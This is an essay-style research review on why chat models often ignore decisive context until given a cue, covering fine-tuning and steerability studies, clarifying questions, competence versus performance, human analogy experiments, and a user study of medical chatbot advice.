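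A stronger test would remove information as well as add it. Phi-3.5-mini already respected the wish for appreciation 93 percent of the time. If it started offering unwanted feedback when researchers removed the direction that the probe reads, but not when they made an equally large change in another direction, that would be good evidence that the model normally uses this information. For the models that fail by default, researchers could strengthen the signal that each message already produces, instead of adding the same vector to all of them. This should increase praise for people who wanted it, while those who wanted criticism should still get it.

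## How fine-tuning sets the default answer

Kwon's probe read a person's wishes from base models almost as well as from chat models, so a chat model probably doesn't get this information from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning could determine what the model does with the information by default. Researchers have a plausible account of how this happens and have measured parts of it, but they haven't measured whether cue dependence grows during training.

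### Rating one reply at a time

Suppose five people ask a chat model when the football season starts, and three mean soccer while two mean American football. A reply with the soccer dates satisfies three of them. The model could instead ask which sport they mean, which satisfies nobody at first but lets it satisfy all five in its next message.

In the usual training procedure, a rater compares possible next replies without seeing how the conversation would continue after each one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why chat models tend to guess what the user means. If the guess matches the rater's own interpretation, the rater may prefer it to a clarifying question, which doesn't answer anything yet.

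The proposed mechanism also relies on the model using the same parameters for every prompt. A style that wins these comparisons on thousands of short, unrelated prompts therefore becomes more likely on prompts that nobody rated. If that style is a direct, complete answer to the most common reading of a question, the model will lean toward it even when some detail calls for a different answer. The model then has a strong prior, a preference that the details of a particular conversation have to outweigh. A cue may work by adding weight to those details.

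Evidence supports some of these steps. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) examined UltraFeedback, a collection of machine-rated replies. Questions appeared in 13.8 percent of the preferred replies and 18.4 percent of the rejected ones.

They also trained the open model Mistral 7B and saved ten versions of it during each stage of training. Each version wrote the supporter's next message at many points in 100 emotional-support conversations. The researchers then checked whether it asked a follow-up question, asked for clarification or acknowledged what the person had said at the same points as the human supporter. Training on example conversations had no clear effect on this agreement, but training on the UltraFeedback preferences lowered it. The correlation between the amount of preference training and agreement was −0.70 for follow-up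 questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgments.

Lower agreement with people doesn't necessarily mean fewer questions. After preference training, Mistral's follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 percent of messages, but its acknowledgments rose from 12 to 19 percent. Clarifying questions made up under 1 percent of messages both before and after, so the difference could be chance. A group of Llama models trained on human ratings used these kinds of message 7 or 12 percent less often, depending on the training method, and their agreement with people dropped by about 40 percent.

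Zhang and colleagues tested the rating step more directly by changing how replies were rated. Simulated users answered each clarifying question, saw the model's next reply, and preferred whichever option led to the answer they expected. With the football question, asking would win by five users to three. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. Three small models trained on these ratings scored 4 to 5 percent higher at giving each user the expected answer than the same models trained on ratings of single replies. This suggests that single-reply ratings undervalue good questions. But the models had already learned to ask questions from examples, so the experiment doesn't show that single-reply ratings are why ordinary chat models don't ask.

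### Predicting one person's answers

If fine-tuning creates a strong prior, it should also make models worse at tasks where the prompt calls for an unusual answer. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Spectrum Tuning*. They distinguish capability elicitation from in-context steerability. In capability elicitation, the prompt brings out something the model can already do, as when a few translated sentences show a base model that it should translate. In-context steerability is the ability to use new information in the prompt to override prior expectations. For instance, a model needs this ability to write an email in a user's style after reading some of their earlier emails.

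Cue dependence may involve both steering and elicitation. The details a user gives should steer the model's default response, while an attention cue elicits an ability the model already has. A model that responded poorly to details but well to elicitation would often miss the context and then recover after a cue. The study compares the two abilities but doesn't test this combination.

It uses more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. In one task, the model reads several of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and predicts the next answer. Other tasks involve predicting which chatbot reply a particular person preferred, or estimating an unknown distribution from a series of numbers. The main measure is the loss:

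loss = −log p(y_k | z, y_0, …, y_{k−1})

Here z is a description of the task, y_0 to y_{k−1} are the examples already given to the model, and y_k is the actual next answer. The loss is low if the model gave that answer a high probability. For tasks with a fixed set of options, Sorensen and colleagues also measured accuracy, which depends only on the option with the highest probability.

The comparison covered the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each chat version could use the best of three prompt formats, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain its results.

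| Measure | Comparisons | Chat version worse | No clear difference | Chat version better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steerability, loss with fixed options | 75 | 61 | 11 | 3 |
| Steerability, loss with free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| General capability, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(The published counts for the two accuracy rows add up to one less than the total.) Chat training mostly preserved or improved capability elicitation but often reduced steerability. Two of the seven gains in steerability came from predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is close to what chat training optimizes.

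Fine-tuning usually changed the loss much more than the accuracy. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1 percent in the base version to 40.4 percent in the chat version, while its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. These losses mean that the base version typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 22 percent, while the chat version gave it less than 2 percent. The chat version was far too confident, with an average gap of 22 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 1.5 for the base version.

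High loss doesn't prove that the chat versions learned less from the examples. The results are averages over different numbers of examples, so a model whose initial predictions were more extreme could have a high average loss even if each example shifted its predictions just as much.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which they did not test: priors too strong for examples to override easily, too much optimization on tasks with a single right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks.

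Their alternative training method, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a base model. Each training text contains a task description followed by many examples in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. It usually has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. For later outputs, it does better if it adapts to the preceding examples. On new tasks with fixed options, the resulting models had lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, they mostly matched the base models.

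Models trained with Spectrum Tuning also gave more varied answers. In 100 attempts at a task with many valid answers, Gemma produced an average of 40.5 different valid ones after Spectrum Tuning, while neither ordinary version averaged more than 6.2. However, the Spectrum-tuned models did worse than chat models on general capability tests and often ignored requirements such as answering in five words.

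When Sorensen and colleagues applied their method to the chat versions, the average loss with fixed options fell from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard Spectrum-Tuned models. A single pass through the new training data restored most of the ability to adapt, so chat training had evidently not destroyed it. They also trained base models in the same format on a small set of ordinary capability tasks, and these models were about as steerable as models trained on an equal amount of Spectrum data. Training on tasks with one right answer therefore does not necessarily reduce steerability, although far more of it, in a different format, might.

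### Variety across answers and within one answer

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) reach a more reassuring conclusion about what chat training removes. They gave the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B 434 short questions on controversial subjects and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On the controversial questions, two answers from the chat version shared an average of 36 percent of their distinct words, compared with 17 percent for the base version.

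But the chat version's answers were also longer, averaging 412 words instead of 37. They often presented both sides, while most of the base version's answers gave a plain yes or no. On the open-ended requests, base answers that contained something the chat answers lacked were usually unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that chat training loses little useful information and moves much of the variety that was spread across several answers into a single one.

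They then tried to get chat-style answers from base models by prompting alone. The most successful prompts contained three questions with the chat version's answers, plus a summary of its answer to the current question. On the open-ended requests, the most similar of five base answers shared 33 percent of its words with a chat answer, about as much as two chat answers share with each other (34 percent). On the controversial questions, the figures were 31 and 36 percent. The summary supplies much of the content, so this shows that a base model can write such an answer, but not that it would come up with the same points by itself.

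These findings are compatible with those of Sorensen and colleagues. Both studies found that chat models vary less from one answer to the next. Lake and colleagues ask whether a typical answer still contains the useful information, while Sorensen and colleagues ask whether a model can adapt its answers to a particular context. An answer that covers both sides of a dispute may be informative, but it doesn't help predict what one person will say. Lake and colleagues tested only small, older models, and they relied on shared words and GPT-4's judgment to compare answers.

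### Steady under rewording, hard to move by context

Qin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were almost always less sensitive to changes of template than their base versions. Together with the results on steerability, this suggests an asymmetry, in which fine-tuning makes models steadier when the wording changes but harder to move when the context should change the answer. A strong prior could explain both effects. By Bayes' rule,

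new odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence.

Suppose a base model favors the usual answer over a better one by 3 to 2, and the chat version favors it by 50 to 1. If an accidental feature of the wording halves these odds, the base model switches to the better answer, at 3 to 4, but the chat model still favors the usual one by 25 to 1. If the user instead mentions a detail that shifts the original odds tenfold toward the better answer, the base model switches, at 3 to 20, but the chat model still favors the usual answer by 5 to 1. If a cue then makes that detail count ten times as much, the chat model switches too, at 1 to 2. The chat model is therefore steady under rewording, but it acts on the context only after a cue.

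The numbers are invented, and real training may also change how much weight a detail gets. The evidence for the two halves of the asymmetry comes from different kinds of measurement, so it doesn't show that one change caused both. A direct test would add the same decisive detail to prompts for a base model and its chat version, then compare how their log-probabilities change. If only the prior differed, the detail would move both models' scores by the same amount, but the chat version would start farther from the point where the answer changes.

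### Steerability as distance

A user who dislikes the default response can ask for something different. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure how close the model then gets to the request. They had models rewrite texts and used simple formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. These four scores place each text at a point in a four-dimensional space. If the original text is at z₀, the user's goal at z* and the model's rewrite at ẑ, the steering error is the distance from the rewrite to the goal, ‖z* − ẑ‖.

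This error has two components. One lies along the line from the original to the goal and shows whether the model went too far or not far enough. The other is at right angles to that line and shows what the model changed without being asked. Dividing each by a suitable distance gives

miscalibration = ‖(z* − ẑ) along the request‖ / ‖z* − z₀‖

side effects = ‖(z* − ẑ) at right angles to the request‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

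Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3, and the user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality. The model produces a text that scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, and the total distance moved was 0.42, so the side effects are 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

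That is close to the median for Llama 3.3 70B, which was 0.718 over 2,048 requests. Within the Llama 3 family, larger models were much better at judging how far to go but only slightly better at avoiding side effects.

Prompt engineering had the same uneven effect. More specific instructions reduced Llama 3.1 8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt omitted a line telling the model to change nothing else. Side effects stayed high under every prompt, although combining direct instructions with that line reduced them somewhat.

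This is probably because a prompt can clarify how large a change the user wants more easily than it can separate qualities that usually occur together. Difficult texts tend to be formal, and models made texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when a request matched this pattern and 0.535 when it went against it, as in "harder to read but less formal".

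The models could produce better rewrites than they usually did. Choosing the best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B gave a lower steering error than a single attempt by any model tested, including GPT-4.1. Chang and colleagues then trained the 8B model on difficulty and formality alone, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better results. Its average steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, partly because the original model had copied the text unchanged in 13 percent of cases, which causes no side effects.

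This study doesn't compare base and chat versions, so it can't show whether fine-tuning caused the side effects. Ordinary writing contains the same link between difficulty and formality, so a base model could learn it before any fine-tuning.

### Guessing instead of asking

Sometimes no cue about the existing context would help because the user has left out something essential. For example, a model can't answer "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" well without knowing the outfit and the event. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues studied such requests in their 2024 paper *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They used a language model to classify 600 requests from a public collection of chats, and it labeled about 23 percent as missing critical information. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly or hedged by covering many possibilities. It sometimes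 refused, and it seldom asked a short clarifying question. Like Zhang and colleagues, the researchers attribute this to ratings of single replies, but they present the explanation as a conjecture.

They also tried two cues on GPT-4, with simulated users who wanted movie recommendations. Telling the model to consider first whether it had enough information barely changed its behavior. Telling it to ask about important factors that the user had not specified worked better, and the recommendations for vague requests improved. But GPT-4 often responded to the vaguest requests with more than three questions, and the simulated users answered them all, whereas a real person might have given up.

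More recent evidence shows a similar gap between what models can detect and what they do. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer the questions, they asked for clarification in at most about 5 percent of cases.

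These figures probably overstate the gap. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition was a general tendency to say "ambiguous", much like the over-activation that Li and colleagues found. The prompt also asked for an answer, which discourages a model from replying with a question. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards models for hiding uncertainty, but their experiment doesn't compare models before and after training.

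A model prompted to ask more questions can easily ask too many. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up and clarifying questions where needed in the emotional-support conversations. Follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 percent of its messages, compared with 28 percent for the human supporters, and their timing still matched the humans' poorly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method therefore separately rewards asking at the right time and asking something useful. It measures a question's usefulness by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed language model assigns to the correct answer.

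*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep et al., 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected quality of the best result after the user replies, minus that of the best result available now. In the football example, answering directly satisfies 60 percent of users and asking first satisfies all of them, so the question is worth 40 percentage points, before subtracting the trouble of replying. If 95 percent of users meant soccer, the question would be worth only 5 points, and answering directly might be better.

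To train a model on this principle, they took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a request for an image. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered, so questions earned credit for the details they helped recover. With one question allowed per missing detail, Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7 percent of the details before training and 78.2 percent after. Without asking questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so the training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

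The improvement also held with human users. In a preregistered study, 76 participants tried to recreate reference images with the original and trained models. With the trained model, they answered fewer questions per image (an average of 2.81, versus 4.90 with the original) and got images closer to the reference. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, but each round took less time.

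The trained models had more trouble learning when to stop asking questions. In conversations with simulated users, models that could decide when to stop usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. The human study avoided this problem by having the model ask a question at every turn until the participant chose to stop or reached the limit of 15 turns.

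## What a success after a cue shows about understanding

Fine-tuning may help explain why a chat model's default response ignores something the model could have used, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands the user's situation. Perhaps the model understood all along and the cue brought this out, or perhaps a model that needs the cue has missed the point. The argument for each view sounds convincing until its steps are checked separately.

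### Two arguments

The argument for hidden understanding starts from the cued answer:

1. With the cue, the model answers well.
2. The cue did not contain the answer.
3. So the model already had what the answer required.

This is most persuasive for an attention cue such as "consider what the goal requires", which adds no facts about cars or car washes.

The argument against understanding starts from the default response:

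1. Whoever understands a situation uses what matters in it without a prompt.
2. The model does not.
3. So the model does not understand the situation.

The strongest form of this argument starts from the premise that the model has the knowledge. Someone could know every fact about car washes and still misjudge a trip to one, because understanding a situation largely consists of seeing which facts are relevant to it. A cue that directs the model to those facts supplies some of that understanding, so whoever wrote the cue deserves part of the credit for the answer.

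### How much a cue can give away

A single correct answer doesn't show that a model "answers well". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as able to do a task only if its chance of success reaches a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. But even perfect reliability may not be enough, because a warning such as "Be careful, this is trickier than it looks" may make the model cautious about every task, even though it doesn't contain the answer. To answer well, the model must also distinguish tasks that need caution from those that don't.

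A leading question such as "Wouldn't it be better to drive?" clearly contains the answer, but a cue that seems empty can contain it too. If a model has just said "walk" and the only other option is "drive", "Are you sure?" can be enough, because any change of answer is a change to the right one. Choosing between two equally likely answers takes one bit of information, and almost any remark after a mistake can supply it. "Are you sure?" would help much less after a wrong diagnosis, because the model would still have to find the right one among hundreds. A cue that gives the answer's first letter falls between these two cases. A cued success is therefore stronger evidence of understanding when the question is open-ended.

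The conclusion that the model "already had what the answer required" can mean that it was able to work out the answer, or that it had already registered the requirement when it recommended walking. The argument shows only the first. A chess player who overlooked a checkmate during a game may find it within a minute of hearing that there is one. The player knew the rules and was able to search, but did not know about the checkmate before the hint. In the same way, a model may work out that the car must be at the car wash only after reading the cue. Finding out whether it had registered this earlier takes other evidence, such as probes.

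### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends that AI researchers borrow Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Psychologists who study infants often have to decide whether a failure reflects missing knowledge. Babies drop their toys without seeming to worry about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. They apparently expect objects to fall, but their poor hand control hides this when they handle toys.

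On this view, a bad default response is a failure of performance and may be weak evidence about competence. The main worry is that this reasoning could excuse any failure. Firestone replies that a fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees may lack the right vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Similarly, nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone finds nothing in the test conditions that would explain the failure.

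Another of Firestone's examples is weaker. Many image networks label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, but networks trained on pictures in which texture didn't predict the label used shape instead. Firestone concludes that networks could use shape all along and that their training hadn't required it. But training changes a network's parameters, so this result shows what such a network can learn, which may differ from what the original could already do. A cue doesn't have this problem because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

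*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) applies the distinction to grammar. A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. Alternatively, the researcher can quote the words in a prompt and ask which word is likely to come next, but then the model must also report on its own predictions. In tests of six models, the direct probabilities generally did as well as the prompts or better. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They suggest that the probabilities could measure competence, and the answers to prompts could measure performance.

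Advice is harder to test this way. Word probabilities directly measure how likely a sentence is under the model, but no measure shows as directly what the model has learned about errands. The probability it assigns to "drive" depends on the particular prompt, and in the tests by Li and colleagues, that probability usually favored the wrong answer too.

Hu and Frank (2024) argue more broadly in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that tests can hide ability. They informally define a task demand as a feature that makes a test harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Turning a sum into a word problem adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, but using larger numbers does not, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

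Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. In the less demanding version, a model passes if it gives the correct answer, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting wrong one. In the more demanding version, it has to write $1.50 itself. They also compared measuring word probabilities directly with asking the models questions about language, as in the earlier study. Models generally did better when the demands were lower, and the difference was larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas they tested, but not for problems like the one about the coat.

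Guessing may explain some of the results, since a model that lacks the tested ability can pick the right answer from a list by chance but will rarely produce it unaided. Guessing can't explain the results for word prediction, which involved no list. Because Hu and Frank tested only base models, their results don't show how much the usual tests underestimate chat models' ability.

Their definition does help explain why people disagree about cued successes, since they may have different abilities in mind. If a test is meant to show whether a model knows what a car wash requires, the mention of 50 meters is a distraction, and a cue that counteracts it makes the test a better measure of that knowledge. But if the test is meant to show whether the model can pick out the decisive fact despite distractions, then resisting the mention of 50 meters is the ability being tested, and the cue does part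 of the task for the model.

### What it means for a model to be able to do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin ask a narrower question than whether a model understands. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They define the model as the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. The sampling method and the system prompt are background conditions of the test. If we also treat cues as background conditions, adding a cue changes the conditions but not the model. Reliable success with the cue can then show that the model has the capability, even if it fails without it.

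It is hard to say what "trying" means for a model. The cue "consider what the goal requires" might be said to get a model to try. A complete worked solution in the prompt would also produce success, but nobody would say that it merely made the model try. Such an account therefore needs a way to distinguish text that gets a model to attempt a task from text that does the task for it. Jo and Li et al. draw this line in different places when they discuss what counts as giving a model information.

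Harding and Sharadin also suggest counting a feature of the setup as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. Suppose a company adds an attention cue to the system prompt of every conversation. The product then gives good advice by default, although the model without the system prompt does not. Whether the cue counts as outside help depends on whether one is judging the model or the product.

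What a model can do alone can differ from what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model, even if the model could not create it alone. The opposite can happen with medical advice, when a model can identify an illness alone but the people who consult it still cannot.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a correct answer shows understanding. When a student defines a haiku correctly, a teacher can reasonably expect the student to recognize one, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few predictable ways. For example, someone who believes the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong.

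To make this precise, they describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set S of test items such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who correctly answers every question in a concept's keystone set must understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding would produce all the right answers. A model may misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, so it can pass the same test and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

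"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports that seven models correctly defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40 percent of the tasks that required producing or editing an example. The published failure rate for classifying examples is 0.55, but 1 on that scale represents random guessing between two options, which is wrong half the time, so the models misclassified about 27 percent. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

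This weakens the argument for hidden understanding. A person who gives the right answer after a general hint has probably grasped the situation, but a model may be able to state a principle but not use it. Many of these failures are also unlikely to have happened because the model overlooked the concept. The classification question, for example, named the concept the model had to apply.

The main objection to the framework is that it treats any slip as a misunderstanding. Under its definition, a model that miscounts one syllable has the wrong interpretation of a haiku, although a human poet can make the same mistake. A related objection is that the tasks Mancoridis and colleagues used may be too hard for people. They answer it by showing errors that someone who understood the concept would not make, but they don't report how people scored on the tasks.

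They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. This only modestly improved the models' chances of getting ten further questions all right. But that is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90 percent of the time would meet it only 35 percent of the time.

In another test, for contradictions, each of nine models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own text in a separate conversation. Their average score was 0.22, on a scale from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for random answers. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the other seven scored 0.19 or less. In a different test, models graded their own answers to questions they had written, including answers they had deliberately made slightly wrong. On the same kind of scale, o3-mini scored 0.66 on this test, compared with 0.03 on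 the first. Apparent incoherence thus depends heavily on the model and the task.

### The general and the tumor

The argument against understanding may set a standard that people don't meet either. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of anthropofabulation, the bias of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. In experiments on analogies, people often need a cue.

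Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a problem about a doctor who has to destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays harm neither. A good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so the general splits the army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time.

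In one experiment, 27 students memorized this story and two unrelated ones in what they believed was a recall test. They then tried to solve the tumor problem. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint, without saying which one or how. Eleven of the 12 found the solution. Of the 15 students who received no hint, three found it, two of them only in part. The two groups had remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling 32 and 34 of its 43 statements on average.

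A second experiment left out the unrelated stories. Of the students who read about the general, 43 percent solved the problem before the hint, and 76 percent had solved it after the hint. Another ten students read an unrelated story instead, which makes them a better control than most experiments on chat models have. One of them solved the problem before reading anything, and the hint to use the story helped none of the others. The group is small, but the result suggests that the hint alone didn't give away the solution.

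Later work supports the general pattern. In Pedone et al.'s (2001) summary of typical results, about 10 percent of people solve the problem without a story, 30 percent solve it with one, and roughly another 50 percent solve it after the hint. Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

People can therefore understand something and still fail to use it without a prompt. The students who got no hint could repeat the story, and most of them could probably have applied it if given the hint, judging by the students who were. Few people would conclude that they had not understood it.

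Someone who doubts that models understand could reply that the comparison is too generous to them. The story concerned a different subject and seemed to belong to a separate task, whereas the need for the car follows from the goal in the user's message. The objection is fair, although more than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's poll also chose walking. A weaker premise still holds, that someone who understands a situation will usually use its obvious and decisive features without a prompt. By this standard, one mistake proves little, but frequent mistakes on easy problems are evidence against a model's understanding.

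Hints can also lead people to apply an analogy that doesn't work. In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak had students devise their own plans for the general, then told them these might help with the tumor. Of the 24 students who had suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, ten proposed spreading the rays out over time, which would affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumor. Only three of the other 21 students proposed this. The students who proposed it may not have believed it would work, since the instructions asked for every idea that came to mind, but people evidently need to be tested for misapplied analogies as much as models do.

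Both arguments are partly right, because people use "understanding" in two ways. Some mean the ability to apply a relevant fact, while others also require noticing that the fact is relevant. A model that succeeds in a well-controlled cue experiment can apply the fact once it is given the cue. If it often fails without the cue, it is poor at noticing what is relevant. Whether to call the first ability alone "understanding" is partly a choice of words, but a user who wants advice needs the model to do both.

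### Which prompt a test should use

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by deciding what they want to know before they choose their prompts. To estimate what a model can do, they should use the best prompt they can find. If a model reliably solves new problems with that prompt, and the prompt doesn't give away the answers, the model can solve such problems, however badly it does with other prompts. Researchers should also estimate dangerous abilities, such as writing phishing emails, this way, because a malicious user can keep trying new prompts.

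Searching for the best prompt can produce a success by chance. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of guessing the answer to a problem under every prompt. Someone who tries 50 prompts once each has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one success, but the winning prompt will still work only 5 percent of the time on later attempts. Showing that the prompt helps therefore requires testing it on new problems, with several attempts at each.

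Failing to find a good prompt proves much less than finding one. If a model fails all 20 attempts with one prompt, its success rate with that prompt is probably below 14 percent, but this sets no limit on what it could do with an untried prompt. A single failure may not even reflect the model's ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls such a failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the cause may be ambiguous wording or a program that misread the answer. It therefore defines capability by a model's consistent behavior over groups of similar problems.

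Multi-prompt evaluation can estimate a model's reliability from a range of realistic wordings. The average over these wordings estimates how often a typical request succeeds, while the worst result matters more when one bad answer could do serious harm. The wordings should include a cue only as often as real users do. In the earlier example, the model recommends driving to the car wash 5 percent of the time by default and 95 percent with an attention cue. Its best prompt shows that it can usually solve the problem, but if one user in ten adds the cue, only 14 percent of users will get the right advice.

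To measure how much a model helps people, researchers have to let people write their own prompts and then check what those people decide. Even a realistic set of wordings isn't enough. Researchers who write the prompts know which facts matter and tend to include them, while real users may leave them out. Users also have to recognize good advice and act on it.

### Ten medical scenarios

A large randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, shows how different these estimates can be. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked them to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed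 the relevant conditions.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the study as the largest user study of language models that help the public with medical decisions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any source they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly.

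| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named a relevant condition, talking to a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, whichever model they used. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. Someone who tested only the models would have expected a large benefit that these users did not get.

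Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia", much as a conspicuous distance can lead a model to recommend walking.

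Participants then had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39 percent were correct, which was only slightly better than the models' suggestions.

Two participants given a scenario that described bleeding around the brain asked GPT-4o about a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent advice in response to very similar messages, but only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is medically important, so the different answers don't simply show sensitivity to wording. The first answer was still dangerous. The other symptoms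 were alarming enough that the model could have asked how the headache began, and the participant had that information in the scenario.

Some users did correct a model. In a conversation about kidney pain, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant steered it to the right conclusion. People without medical training can therefore sometimes supply a useful cue, though they are unlikely to when they don't know which symptom matters.

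On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, while their users did so in less than 34.5 percent. This gap probably overstates how much accuracy was lost in the conversations. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so a longer list had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Comparing the courses of action they chose is fairer because everyone chose just one, and that gap was much smaller. The participants were also acting out an illness they did not have. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so newer models might do better, especially if they ask more questions.

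Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these results. The models sometimes scored over 80 percent on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20 percent. In another test, GPT-4o played the patient. It named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, but it did well in different scenarios than real people did.
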